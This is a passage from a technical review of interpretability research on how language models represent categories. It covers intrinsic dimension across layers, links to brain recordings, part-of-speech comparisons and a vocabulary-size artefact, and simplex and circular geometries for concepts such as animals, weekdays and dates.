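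The divergence also depends on the choice of linear measure. Suppose that 10 directions share 90% of the variance equally and 1,000 others share the remaining 10% equally. The participation ratio is about 12, but it takes 910 directions to reach 99% of the variance. A 99% cutoff mostly counts weak directions, which have little effect on the participation ratio or on the entropy of the variance shares. This helps explain why Schulte and Rügamer found entropy curves that resembled the GRIDE estimates, while Lee and colleagues found a sharp contrast between linear and nonlinear dimension.

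### Predicting brain recordings

Neuroscientists have found that hidden states from the middle of a language model often predict brain activity better than those near its output. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) asked whether the dimension peak could help explain this. They used brain scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcast stories. For every layer of four models, they fitted a linear map from the hidden states to the activity in each small volume of the brain and tested its predictions on new recordings.

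Layers with higher dimension predicted brain activity better. The correlation across layers between the GRIDE estimate and prediction accuracy was 0.85 to 0.96, depending on the model. Linear dimension with a 99% cutoff correlated about as strongly, at 0.86 to 0.96, so these results don't favour GRIDE, the nonlinear measure, over the linear one. The participation ratio also correlated strongly with accuracy in the three OPT models, but its correlation was −0.05 in Pythia-6.9B.

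Any two curves that rise towards the middle layers and then fall will correlate strongly, so these correlations are limited evidence of a link between dimension and brain prediction. Cheng and Antonello therefore checked how the curves changed during Pythia's training. The layer with the highest dimension shifted and settled at layer 13, where brain prediction also became best. A fixed effect of layer position would not produce such a shift. But training improves many aspects of a model at once, so this result does not show why the two peaks coincide.

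The 2026 follow-up, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, covers six language models and three speech models, and adds recordings from nine people with electrodes on the surface of the brain. In the language models, the correlation between a layer's dimension and how accurately it predicted brain activity was 0.82 to 0.97 for the electrodes. For the scans it was 0.82 to 0.94 in five models, but only 0.33 in the smallest Pythia model. Next-token prediction is a poor explanation for why some layers predict brain activity best, because it kept improving up to the last layer, while brain prediction was best at 40 to 70% of the depth.

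Two experiments in the follow-up go beyond correlation. In one, the researchers trained a layer of the speech model WavLM to predict brain scans. Its dimension increased, and so did the amount of information about meaning that they could read from it. In the other, they gave every word a random vector and passed it through random functions to create artificial representations of high dimension. Raising the representations' dimension beyond 150 barely improved their predictions, which levelled off at a correlation of about 0.04 with actual brain activity. Layers of the trained models had lower dimension but reached more than 0.1.

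High dimension alone therefore does not make a representation resemble brain activity. The researchers conclude that rich information about language causes both the high dimension and the good predictions, and the WavLM experiment is consistent with this. They also describe high dimension as necessary for good predictions, but neither experiment tests that claim. Testing it would require lowering a layer's dimension while preserving its information about language.

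The layer that best predicts brain activity can come after the peak in dimension. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) tests how well a language model's hidden states for image captions predict activity in visual areas of the brain. The predictions were best after the high-dimensional phase, closer to the valley in dimension that Valeriani and colleagues consider richest in meaning.

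## Whether some categories have higher dimension than others

A dimension curve estimated from thousands of mixed passages doesn't show whether nouns, for example, fill more dimensions than prepositions. Parts of speech are the best-studied case, because software can label every word and any long text contains thousands of examples. Several studies have found a higher dimension for nouns and verbs than for words like "of" and "the". At least part of this difference comes from the number of different words in each class.

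### Open and closed classes

Linguists call nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs open classes because speakers keep adding new words to them. Pronouns, prepositions and determiners such as "the" are closed classes, which are small and rarely change. Open-class words are also called content words, and closed-class words are also called function words.

Domenichelli, Brunato and Dell'Orletta (*Linguistic Profiling of Transformer Embedding Geometry*, 2026) compared the hidden states of such groups in BERT and GPT-2, using grammatically annotated English web text. They measured linear and nonlinear dimension. Open-class words had higher dimension than short function words, and their variance was spread more evenly over the available directions. Longer words and predicates with several dependents (such as a verb with a subject and an object) also had high dimension, while modifiers that precede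 the word they modify had low dimension. The researchers conclude that richness of meaning and a central place in the sentence both affect the geometry.

These groups overlap a good deal. Most of the shortest English words are function words, and a determiner comes before its noun, so the contrasts in length, position and part of speech may largely reflect the same difference. The groups also differ in how many distinct words they contain, since English has very few two-letter words and many eight-letter ones. Osman and colleagues point out that Domenichelli and colleagues noted the difference in lexical diversity between open and closed classes but did not isolate its effect.

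An earlier study, *The Role of Eye-Tracking Data in Encoder-Based Models* (Domenichelli, Dini and colleagues, 2025), found the same order using only a linear measure. It examined XLM-RoBERTa-base, a multilingual encoder, on about 13,000 Italian and 12,000 English sentences. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns had the highest dimension, and function words and punctuation had lower dimension. The researchers then trained the model further to predict how long people's eyes rest on each word. For Italian, the dimension of all words together fell from about 650 to less than 100 in the last layer, and the differences between parts of speech mostly disappeared above layer 6. The gap between nouns and prepositions therefore depends on what a model has been trained to do.

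Vocabulary size affects linear measures too. If context had no influence, every occurrence of a given preposition would have the same hidden state, and 43 prepositions would span at most 42 dimensions. Context adds further directions, but differences between the words themselves can contribute at most 42, compared with 2,599 for a set of 2,600 nouns.

### Each part of speech through the layers

Vallisa and colleagues studied eight parts of speech in two encoders and two decoders. They used 539 documents, averaging 1,218 words each, from a varied collection of text. They estimated dimension within each document and then averaged the estimates over documents.

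Their method draws two balls around each token's hidden state, one with radius $r$ and a smaller one with radius $\tau r$, and counts the neighbours in each. If the density is constant, the smaller ball should contain about a fraction $\tau^d$ of the neighbours in $d$ dimensions. Averaging the two counts over all tokens of one part of speech gives

$$\hat d = \frac{\log(\bar k_{\text{small}}/\bar k_{\text{large}})}{\log \tau}.$$

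For example, if nouns have an average of 100 neighbours in the large ball and 35 in a ball with 0.9 times its radius, the estimate is $\log 0.35/\log 0.9$, or about 10. The neighbours can be any words in the document, not only nouns. The method chooses a separate neighbourhood size for each token.

The researchers conclude that function words expand into more dimensions earlier than content words and collapse sooner. The details vary by model:

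| Model | Type | Where the estimated dimension peaks |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | encoder | function words on a broad plateau in the middle layers, content words later |
| BigBird-RoBERTa-large | encoder | determiners, pronouns and proper nouns decline over the first half, then share a peak at layer 13 |
| Gemma-2-2B | decoder | function words, verbs and adverbs at layer 6 and again at 11–13, nouns and adjectives later |
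| Llama-3.2-3B | decoder | prepositions at layer 4; pronouns, determiners and adverbs at 9; all classes at 15; pronouns and determiners again at 19 |

ModernBERT fits the conclusion best. In Gemma, verbs and adverbs are open classes but peak in dimension along with the function words. In Llama, pronouns and determiners have another peak after the one that all classes share, which is hard to reconcile with an early collapse. In all four models, the differences in dimension between parts of speech shrink in the last layers.

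Encoders and decoders also differ in how much they rearrange the neighbours of function words. Vallisa and colleagues measured this with information imbalance, which compares nearest neighbours between layers. In the encoders, function words kept more of their first-layer neighbours than other words did, but in the decoders they kept the fewest, especially in the middle layers. The researchers' explanation is that an encoder can connect "the" to its noun from the start, whereas a decoder must process the noun first. But a decoder's hidden state at "the" never receives information from a later noun. A likelier reason is that the decoder predicts the next word from "the", so the hidden states of different occurrences of "the" move apart as the model computes which nouns could follow.

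Because decoders see only earlier words, the researchers used only the encoders in a further experiment, on 928 medical abstracts from 15 specialties. They averaged the hidden states of each abstract's function words and trained a classifier to predict the specialty from the result. Accuracy rose steeply around layer 19, until function words predicted the specialty almost as well as content words did. Accuracy was higher in layers where the dimension was lower, most clearly for determiners, pronouns and prepositions. This fits the idea that function words take on meaning from their surroundings as their dimension falls, but accuracy and dimension both change with depth, so the correlation alone is weak evidence of a connection.

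### Recognising function words by geometry alone

Vallisa and colleagues also tested whether a word's grammatical role can be predicted from geometry. They picked 10,000 tokens at random and, at every layer of all four models, measured the dimension around each token and how far its nearest neighbours had changed rank. They gave a linear classifier only these measurements, not the word or its hidden state. As a control, they scrambled each token's measurements.

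| Measurements | Function or content word: accuracy | F1 | Seven parts of speech: accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension and neighbours | 0.878 | 0.830 | 0.529 | 0.540 |
| Dimension only | 0.850 | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.487 |
| Neighbours only | 0.830 | 0.748 | 0.424 | 0.441 |
| Scrambled | 0.593 | 0.389 | 0.171 | 0.167 |

Accuracy on the first task was 0.80 to 0.81 with measurements from any one of the four models alone. Judging by the scores, about 37% of the tokens were function words, so a classifier that always answered "content word" would have an accuracy of about 0.63, well below the result of 0.878.

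The paper's conclusion that local geometry encodes grammatical role independently of which word it is goes too far, because the geometry can also depend on how often the word occurs in the document. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty, so a text of 1,000 words contains it about 50 times, while most nouns occur only once or a few times. In the early layers, the nearest neighbours of one "the" are mostly other occurrences of "the". A noun that occurs once can only have different words as neighbours. The classifier could therefore recognise many function words by their repetition alone. A fair test would compare function and content words that occur equally often in the same document, or check how well a count of occurrences does on the same task.

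### The order reverses

Osman and colleagues showed how much repeated words can affect a category's estimated dimension. They took 10,000 occurrences of nouns and 10,000 of prepositions from Wikipedia, each with its preceding context. They then estimated the dimension of each category's representations in Qwen3-8B with GRIDE, which compares each point's distances to a nearer and a farther neighbour. Nouns had a substantially higher dimension at nearly every layer, but the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 different prepositions.

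A repeat of the comparison used 25 different nouns and 25 different prepositions, each occurring 400 times, and this time the prepositions had the higher dimension. The model, the estimator and the number of samples were the same.

To find out why, the researchers built eleven datasets of 10,000 noun occurrences each, using 1, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 different nouns. Within a dataset, every noun was equally frequent. The contexts were always different, so only the variety of the final words changed. The researchers estimated the dimension of each dataset at six neighbourhood scales. Datasets with few nouns formed a group with low estimates and datasets with many nouns formed a group with high estimates, and the boundary between the groups moved with the scale.

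### Within one word or across many

Simple counting explains the boundary. Suppose a dataset has $N$ samples and $n$ different words, so that each word occurs $m = N/n$ times. Around any hidden state there are then $m-1$ others that belong to the same word. Assume that these are all closer than any hidden state of a different word. Let $k$ be the rank of the farther neighbour in the comparison, so that the nearer one has rank $k/2$. There are three cases:

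- If $k < m$, both neighbours are the same word. The estimate describes how one word varies with context, which Osman and colleagues call the local regime.
- If $k/2 < m \le k$, the nearer neighbour is the same word and the farther one is a different word.
- If $m \le k/2$, both neighbours are different words. The estimate describes how the words are arranged relative to one another, which is the global regime.

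The change begins when $m = k$. Since $m = N/n$, this happens at

$$n = \frac{N}{k}.$$

With 10,000 samples and $k=128$, the boundary is at about 78 words, and the global regime begins at about 156. At most $m-1$ of the $k$ nearest neighbours can be the same word, so at least a fraction $1-(m-1)/k$ must be different words:

| Different words | Samples per word | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour | Neighbours that must be other words |
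|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 400 | same word | same word | 0% |
| 50 | 200 | same word | same word | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | same word | other word | 23% |
| 250 | 40 | other word | other word | 70% |
| 1,000 | 10 | other word | other word | 93% |
| 10,000 | 1 | other word | other word | 100% |

The rule has no adjustable parameters, and it predicted the boundary correctly at all six scales. If the rule is right, the transition should depend only on the ratio $k/m$. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against this ratio, the curves for scales from 16 to 512 nearly coincided at each of four layers, with somewhat more noise at the last. The boundary also appeared where predicted in seven other models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. It did not move when Osman and colleagues replaced GRIDE with the maximum-likelihood estimator, or when they mixed nouns with verbs, adjectives, adverbs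 and names.

The assumption that occurrences of a word stay together holds less well near the output. The researchers counted how many of each hidden state's $m-1$ nearest neighbours came from the same word. In the early and middle layers, nearly all did. In the final layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most diverse datasets, which is still far above chance. A dataset can therefore be in the local regime by the rule and still have neighbours from other words in the last few layers.

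### Why nouns came out higher

In the unmatched comparison, the 10,000 nouns averaged about 4 samples per word, so at $k=128$ about 98% of a noun's neighbours had to be samples of other words. The prepositions averaged about 230 samples per word, enough for both the 64th and the 128th neighbour to be samples of the same preposition. The noun estimate therefore reflected the arrangement of the whole vocabulary, while the preposition estimate mostly reflected how a single word varies with context.

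Comparing the hidden states of many nouns with those of a single preposition can make nouns appear to have higher dimension, even if they don't when both classes are measured the same way. Suppose that the hidden states of one noun have dimension 10, those of one preposition have dimension 12, and both classes have dimension 20 when measured across words. The unmatched comparison gives 20 for nouns and 12 for prepositions, while comparing one noun with one preposition gives 10 and 12.

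The averages are a simplification because words in natural text are not equally frequent. A rare preposition might occur only a few times in 10,000 samples, so its neighbours would be other prepositions. But a few common words such as "of" and "in" make up most of the preposition samples, so most samples' neighbours should still be the same word. Few nouns are common enough for this to happen.

In the matched comparison, each word occurs 400 times, so both estimates are in the local regime. The result suggests that prepositions vary with context in more independent ways than nouns do. This agrees with an earlier finding, which Vallisa and colleagues cite, that the hidden states of function words are less similar across contexts. It also makes sense linguistically, since "of" means little until one knows what it connects. But the reported reversal comes from one model at one neighbourhood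 scale with 25 words per class, so it is better evidence against the unmatched comparison than for a general law about prepositions.

Matching the vocabularies also removes real variation among nouns. Nouns are an open class, and the variety of things they can name is part of what makes them nouns, so a researcher who wants to know how many dimensions the whole class occupies has reason to include thousands of them. The unmatched comparison is flawed because it compares this quantity for nouns with a different quantity for prepositions.

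### Which findings are affected

The artefact could most directly affect the nonlinear part of Domenichelli and colleagues' result, because their open and closed classes differ in the way that produces it. It would also create a gap in the direction they found, since estimates across words were higher than estimates within a word. The comparison between short and long words has the same problem. Without the number of samples for each word, one can't tell how much of the gap would remain without the artefact, but the rule gives no reason to expect all of it to vanish. Their linear estimates don't jump when a neighbourhood extends beyond a word, but they are still sensitive to vocabulary size.

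The same objection applies to a finding about token frequency. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) reports that Ruppik and colleagues found common tokens in low-dimensional neighbourhoods and rare or specialised tokens in higher-dimensional ones. The number of occurrences alone could produce this pattern, because only common tokens occur often enough to fill their neighbourhoods with their own occurrences.

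Vallisa and colleagues' study is a less clear case. The formula $n = N/k$ does not apply directly, because their neighbours come from the whole document and each token has its own neighbourhood size. The comparison depends instead on whether a word occurs often enough in the document to fill that neighbourhood. Because "the" sometimes does and most nouns do not, differences in the level of dimension between the two are suspect, even though the neighbours are drawn from all parts of speech.

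Their results on timing are safer in one respect, since each curve follows the same tokens through the network and a constant difference in vocabulary would not move its peak. But partway through, the neighbours of "the" can change from other occurrences of "the" to different words, which would raise the dimension estimate and look like an expansion. This would be a real event in the model, close to what Vallisa and colleagues describe as a reorganisation of neighbourhoods, but it need not mean that the hidden state of "the" has begun to vary in more independent ways. Measuring the share of same-word neighbours at every layer would show which of the two happens.

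Some comparisons between kinds of text avoid this difficulty by matching the final words. Baroni and colleagues compared nested and linked clauses that ended in the same verbs equally often, so both are far inside the local regime and vocabulary can't explain the higher dimension of nested clauses. It also can't explain why clauses joined by "or" had a higher dimension than those joined by "and" in every model except Pythia, since only the conjunction differed. In their test of ambiguity, the final words vary between pairs but are the same within each pair, so they can't explain that difference in dimension either.

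The difference Cheng and colleagues found between ordinary and shuffled text still holds for the same reason. Dimension peaks in the middle layers in both regimes.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Osman and colleagues advise checking which regime each category falls into, and they consider categories in the same regime directly comparable. But their own results show that a stricter rule is needed. Within the local regime, datasets with fewer nouns, and therefore more samples of each, had higher estimates, even though all the words were nouns. A likely reason is that when a word has only slightly more than $k$ samples, the $k$-th neighbour lies near the edge of its cloud, which lowers the estimate.

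In the global regime, by contrast, more nouns gave higher estimates, though the gain soon levelled off. At $k=512$, the results for 2,500 and 5,000 nouns were almost identical. At least 99.4% and 99.8% of the neighbours, respectively, had to be different words, so doubling the vocabulary hardly changed the neighbourhoods.

A fair comparison therefore needs the same number of different words in each category, the same number of samples per word and the same neighbourhood scale. Researchers can then use many samples of each word and a small $k$ to compare how words vary with context, or one sample of each word to compare how the words in a category are arranged.

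The second question is hard to answer for closed classes. Forty-three prepositions would provide only 43 points, and a nearest-neighbour estimate from so few has a random error of about 15% even if all its assumptions hold. Repeating the measurement with new contexts would average out some of the error but would not add any prepositions. An alternative is to use several samples per word and a larger scale. With 43 equally frequent words, 10,000 samples and $k=512$, both neighbours would usually be samples of other words. The result could then be compared with that for 43 nouns.

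Position in the text needs matching too. Domenichelli and colleagues found that the first tokens of sentences form a compact cluster in GPT-2, and "the" and "it" begin sentences far more often than most nouns. Osman and colleagues partly controlled for position by always placing the word in the fourth sentence. Frequency in the training data is harder to match, because even common nouns are much rarer than "of".

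For categories of whole texts, such as school subjects or emotions, repetition can take other forms. Osman and colleagues suggest that passages from a technical field might cluster more tightly than general text, which could put the two in different regimes even if their final words were equally varied. Prompts that share solved examples could have the same effect. If 200 chemistry questions follow the same five examples and 200 law questions each follow a different set, the chemistry prompts may behave like many occurrences of a single word. Checking which texts are each other's nearest neighbours would detect this, but counting different words would not.

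## What shapes categories take, and tests that alter them

A dimension estimate does not determine the shape of a category. A line and a ring both have an intrinsic dimension of one, and the seven days of the week could lie along either, or at the corners of a solid figure in no order. Researchers therefore propose a shape and check whether a model's vectors fit it. The main proposal for unordered categories, such as kinds of animal, is a simplex, the family of figures that includes the triangle and the tetrahedron, and for ordered categories, such as days of the week, it is a curve.

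### A vector for "animal"

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive the simplex from how a model scores possible next tokens. The model has an output vector for every token in its vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its output vector and the final hidden state. Park and colleagues first whiten the output vectors, which means rescaling the space so that the vectors have the same variance in every direction. Applying the opposite rescaling to the hidden states leaves all the model's probabilities unchanged.

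Let $g(y)$ be the whitened output vector of token $y$ and $h$ the rescaled hidden state. The log-odds between two tokens are then

$$\log\frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_0)} = h\cdot\big(g(y_1)-g(y_0)\big),$$

and adding a vector $v$ to $h$ changes them by $v\cdot(g(y_1)-g(y_0))$, whatever the text was.

A vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without favouring one animal over another. Adding it leaves the odds between "dog" and "cat" unchanged only if both words have the same inner product with it. The same is true of "table" and "car", since neither is an animal. A perfect animal vector therefore has one inner product with every animal word and a smaller one with every other word. A suitable choice of origin makes the smaller one zero.

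This also gives the vector a length. If $u$ is the unit vector in the animal direction and $u\cdot g(y)=b$ for every animal word, Park and colleagues define the animal vector as $\ell_{\text{animal}}=b\,u$. All animal words then lie on a flat slice perpendicular to the vector and passing through its tip. With lengths defined, it makes sense to subtract one category's vector from another's.

Park and colleagues represent the concept "kind of animal" as a shape whose corners are the vectors for its values, such as mammal, bird and fish. The bird vector has a positive inner product with bird words, while the mammal and fish vectors have an inner product of zero with them, so no linear combination of those two can equal the bird vector. Each corner therefore adds a new dimension, which makes the shape a simplex. Its sides can differ in length, unlike those of the regular simplex found in neural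 collapse.

A hierarchy gives right angles. Adding the animal vector should not change the odds between mammals and other animals, while the difference $\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}}$ is the direction that does change them. Whitening is meant to make directions perpendicular when the model can vary the two things independently, so

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0.$$

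By the same reasoning, the animal vector is perpendicular to the difference between the mammal and bird vectors. These results hold only if perfect vectors exist. Park and colleagues think training is unlikely to create such vectors, and they expect the products to scatter around the two ideal values.

### Nonsense categories form simplices too

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) ran Park and colleagues' code on meaningless categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated words such as "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". These categories also formed a simplex and showed the same right angles. The real animal categories did too when the researchers replaced the model's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

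The simplex is the easier result to explain because three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line. Similarly, a handful of category vectors will practically always form a simplex in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B, the model used in the main experiments.

Golechha and colleagues illustrate the right angles with invented categories. Suppose a vocabulary has six tokens, a to f, and whitening has made their vectors perpendicular, each with length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". By Park and colleagues' definition, the blegg vector is the average of its three tokens, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), and the lant vector is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their difference is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with the blegg vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two are perpendicular. (Golechha and colleagues add the token vectors instead of averaging them, which gives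 a nonzero product, but their argument holds with averages.) The calculation works for any category inside another, whatever the words mean.

A real vocabulary has far more tokens than its vectors have dimensions, so the vectors can't all be perpendicular. But the cosine between two random directions in 2,048 dimensions is typically about 0.02 in magnitude, so the relation still holds approximately.

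Golechha and colleagues also tested emotion words and objected that joy looked perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Park replied to an earlier version of the critique that the plot did not use a vector for joy. When he estimated one from the same word lists, its cosine with sadness was 0.22. Two vectors with a small positive cosine can still point in opposite directions when measured from a point other than the origin. For example, if joy is at (1, 0.8) and sadness at (1, −0.8), their cosine is 0.22, but they point in exactly opposite directions from (1, 0), which could represent what all emotions share.

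### What survives the objection

Park conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines, and a revised version of the paper added several. Park and colleagues took their data from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and used the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma-2B's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, the label-based method that revealed relations between words in Gemma-2-2b.

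One baseline replaced each parent category with a random one, and the cosine between the parent and the difference was far from zero. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the right angles are not just a by-product of high dimension. The baseline does rule out the simplest version of the objection, because subtracting an unrelated vector gives a result that points away from that vector. If the two original vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is −0.71. But the baseline doesn't rule out the blegg argument, which depends only on one word list containing the other.

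To address that, Park and colleagues ran a second baseline in which they shuffled the output vectors among the words, so the "animal" list kept its size and its sublists but pointed to arbitrary tokens. The right angles remained, as expected from the blegg argument. The researchers then estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of the words, so that a child category's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. The right angles remained for the real vectors, but the cosine shifted to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

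Meaningless categories should produce a shift of this size. If the token vectors are perpendicular and the child has half as many words as the parent, the calculation from the blegg example gives −0.24. About 30% of the child's sampled words are missing from the parent's sample, and in shuffled data these words don't tend to point along the parent's vector. In the real data they do, so an animal word that wasn't used to estimate the animal vector still has about the right product with it.

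Park and colleagues also tested directly whether category vectors generalise to new words. They estimated each vector from 70% of the category's words and scaled its products with word vectors so that members would ideally score 1. The held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. With shuffled vectors, the held-out members also fell to about 0. This test is the best evidence in the paper, and neither a simplex nor a right angle can demonstrate such generalisation.

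Related categories such as mammal and bird also had similar vectors in the real data but nearly perpendicular ones after shuffling. This similarity does not follow from the right-angle relations alone, since the vectors for a and b in the blegg example are perpendicular. The vectors' lengths may also be informative. A reader who drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, but their corners were closer to the centre than those of the animal categories. The reader reported this in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, the post that first raised the objection.

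Later work found the hierarchy with a more demanding test. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) infers that one concept is a kind of another when the first concept's vector projects strongly onto the second's attributes. When checked against WordNet, these inferences had F1 scores of up to 77.1 out of 100 for animals in a Llama model and 75.6 for food in a Gemma model, consistently higher than the scores from using random directions or category averages.

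Each point in Park and colleagues' analysis is the output vector for a single word, so the points describe the model's vocabulary rather than the clouds of hidden states that texts produce. Their whitening method works only at the final layer, and they leave the geometry of earlier layers open.

### Weekdays in a ring

A simplex has no order because every corner connects directly to every other, so a simplex for weekdays would represent Monday as no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange weekdays and months in circles, with December next to January. They used a sparse autoencoder to isolate the relevant part of the hidden states in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. In GPT-2, the years of the twentieth century formed an open curve.

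The random-category objection is somewhat weaker against these shapes because their points fall in a meaningful order. Any seven points can be joined into a ring in 360 different orders, counting mirror images as the same, and only one is the order of the week. For twelve months, there are about 20 million possible orders. A random arrangement would therefore rarely show the calendar order, unless the researchers chose the viewing angle to bring it out.

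A two-dimensional plot can hide part of a category's shape. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted the weekday and month data from Mistral in three dimensions. The points form a loop that looks like a circle in two dimensions but also weaves up and down through the third.

Modell and colleagues found similar loops for colour names and dates in vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model. The colours followed the order of the colour wheel. For the years in GPT-2, they linked each point to its 10 nearest neighbours and measured its distance from 1900 along these links. The resulting order had a rank correlation of more than 0.99 with the true order.

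They suggest that the curves bend because bending lets later layers compute more with linear operations. Suppose three values lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1. No flat boundary can separate the middle one from the other two. The same obstacle lowered manifold capacity for grammatical depth in BERT. If the line bends so that each value $z$ sits at $(z, z^2)$, the points become (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a horizontal line at height 1/2 separates the middle one from the others.

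### Distance along the curve

Researchers often use cosine similarity to measure how closely two concepts are related, but on a bent curve it isn't obvious what the cosine measures. Modell and colleagues give an answer that rests on two assumptions. The first is that each value of a concept, such as a date, corresponds to exactly one point of unit length and that the correspondence is continuous in both directions. The second is that for nearby values $z$ and $z'$, the cosine depends only on the distance $d$ between them:

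$$\cos\big(\phi(z),\phi(z')\big)=g(d^2),$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the vector for $z$ and $g$ is some smooth function that decreases from 1 at $d=0$. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. A short step therefore satisfies

$$\|\phi(z)-\phi(z')\|^2 = 2-2g(d^2)\approx -2g'(0)\,d^2.$$

A short step along the curve is $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as long as $d$, the corresponding step through the concept. The length of any path is the sum of its short steps, so the same factor relates every path on the curve to the corresponding path through the concept. Distances along the curve are therefore proportional to distances between the concept's values, even if the curve twists through many dimensions and $g$ is unknown.

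If months are represented by vectors of length 1 and adjacent months have a cosine similarity of 0.92, each step between adjacent months has length $\sqrt{2-1.84}=0.4$. The shortest path from January to July through the adjacent months has six steps, so its length is 2.4. The straight-line distance between January and July must be smaller, because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. On this account, cosine similarity is a good guide to distance only between near neighbours, and longer distances have to be added up along the curve.

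The result leaves the choice of distance to the researcher. If a model spaces the numbers 1, 10 and 100 evenly, the second assumption fails for ordinary differences but may hold for differences between logarithms. A researcher who picks the distance after seeing the data can make many curves fit, so the competing distances need to be tested on data not used to make the choice.

### Comparing candidate shapes

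Supervised multidimensional scaling provides such a test. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. The researcher first turns each hypothesis about shape into a list of ideal distances. For dates numbered from 0 (1 January) to 1 (31 December), some of these are roughly:

| Shape | 1 January to 1 April | 1 January to 1 July | 1 January to 31 December |
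|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Semicircle | 0.77 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| Circle | 1.41 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Separate clusters | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The method then looks for a linear projection $W$ of the hidden states $x_i$ into three dimensions that reproduces the ideal distances $d_{ij}$ as closely as possible. It does this by minimising

$$\sum_{i<j}\left(\|W(x_i-x_j)\|^2-d_{ij}^2\right)^2.$$

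With thousands of coordinates to choose from, a projection could force almost any shape onto the examples used to fit it. Tiblias and colleagues therefore score the projection on held-out examples, using a measure called stress:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\left(\|W(x_i-x_j)\|-d_{ij}\right)^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}.$$

A stress of zero means the distances between the held-out points exactly match the ideal distances. The researcher repeats the procedure for every candidate shape and prefers the one with the lowest stress.

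Tiblias and colleagues compared seven candidate shapes: the four in the table, logarithmic versions of the line and the semicircle, and a circle with discrete steps. Their prompts described three people and asked a question about time, such as who took a bus first. The main models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Calendar dates formed a circle, and other kinds of time expression formed lines or clusters.

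Different shapes often had similar stress scores, so the researchers repeated the fit on many splits of the data and chose a shape only if its average score was the best and differed significantly from every alternative's. This is stricter than judging the shape by eye from a plot, but it can only rank the shapes on the list. The best of them could still be a poor fit for a loop that weaves like the one in Modell and colleagues' work.

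### Changing the hidden state

Even a shape that passes such a test may not affect the model's output. Hidden states contain much information that later layers don't use, and shape could correlate with accuracy because better-trained models have both the shape and higher accuracy. Researchers can resolve this ambiguity with an intervention, in which they keep the prompt the same, change the hidden state at one layer and let the remaining layers run. Any difference in the output must then come from the change.

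Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the few directions in which they had found a shape, and the models' answers got worse. Equivalent noise in random directions had a negligible effect, so the models use information in the directions that contain the shape. But noise would destroy that information whether the representations of dates lay on a circle, on a line or in no order at all, so the experiment doesn't show that the shape matters.

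Some tests that look like interventions reveal less. Park and colleagues added the direction from plant to animal to the final hidden state, which raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average. The log-odds between mammals and reptiles shifted by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, and a shift of that size changes the odds between an individual mammal and reptile by a factor of about 3. Because the final hidden state goes straight to the output vectors, all these shifts can be calculated by multiplying the added direction by those vectors, and they would be the same for any prompt. The test therefore confirms the geometry of the vocabulary but doesn't show how the model uses it while processing text.

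### Counting characters in Claude

Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a model computing with a curve. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. To predict a line break, the model must compute how many characters the current line has and whether the next word fits. It receives only tokens, so it has to work out the character count from them.

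The researchers found that the model adds up the lengths of the tokens and represents the running total as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions. Individual features from a sparse autoencoder each respond to one stretch of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain each respond to one part of a room. Attention heads then rotate this curve relative to the curve for the line's width, so that the two match when the line is nearly full. Several heads together estimate how many characters remain on the line.

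In the last step, the model compares the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. It represents these two numbers in perpendicular directions. If 6 characters remain and the next word needs 9, the point is (6, 9), and if 12 remain, it is (12, 9). All the cases in which the word doesn't fit lie on one side of the diagonal where the two numbers are equal, so a flat boundary is enough to decide whether to break the line.

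Gurnee and colleagues confirmed parts of this account by changing the hidden states. They also used it to construct "visual illusions", character sequences that disrupt the count and lead the model to misjudge the line. These new failures are strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a description that merely fitted the original data would probably not have led to them. But the count is a simple quantity with a known value at every token, and few abstract categories have a comparable measure.

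### Steering along a curve

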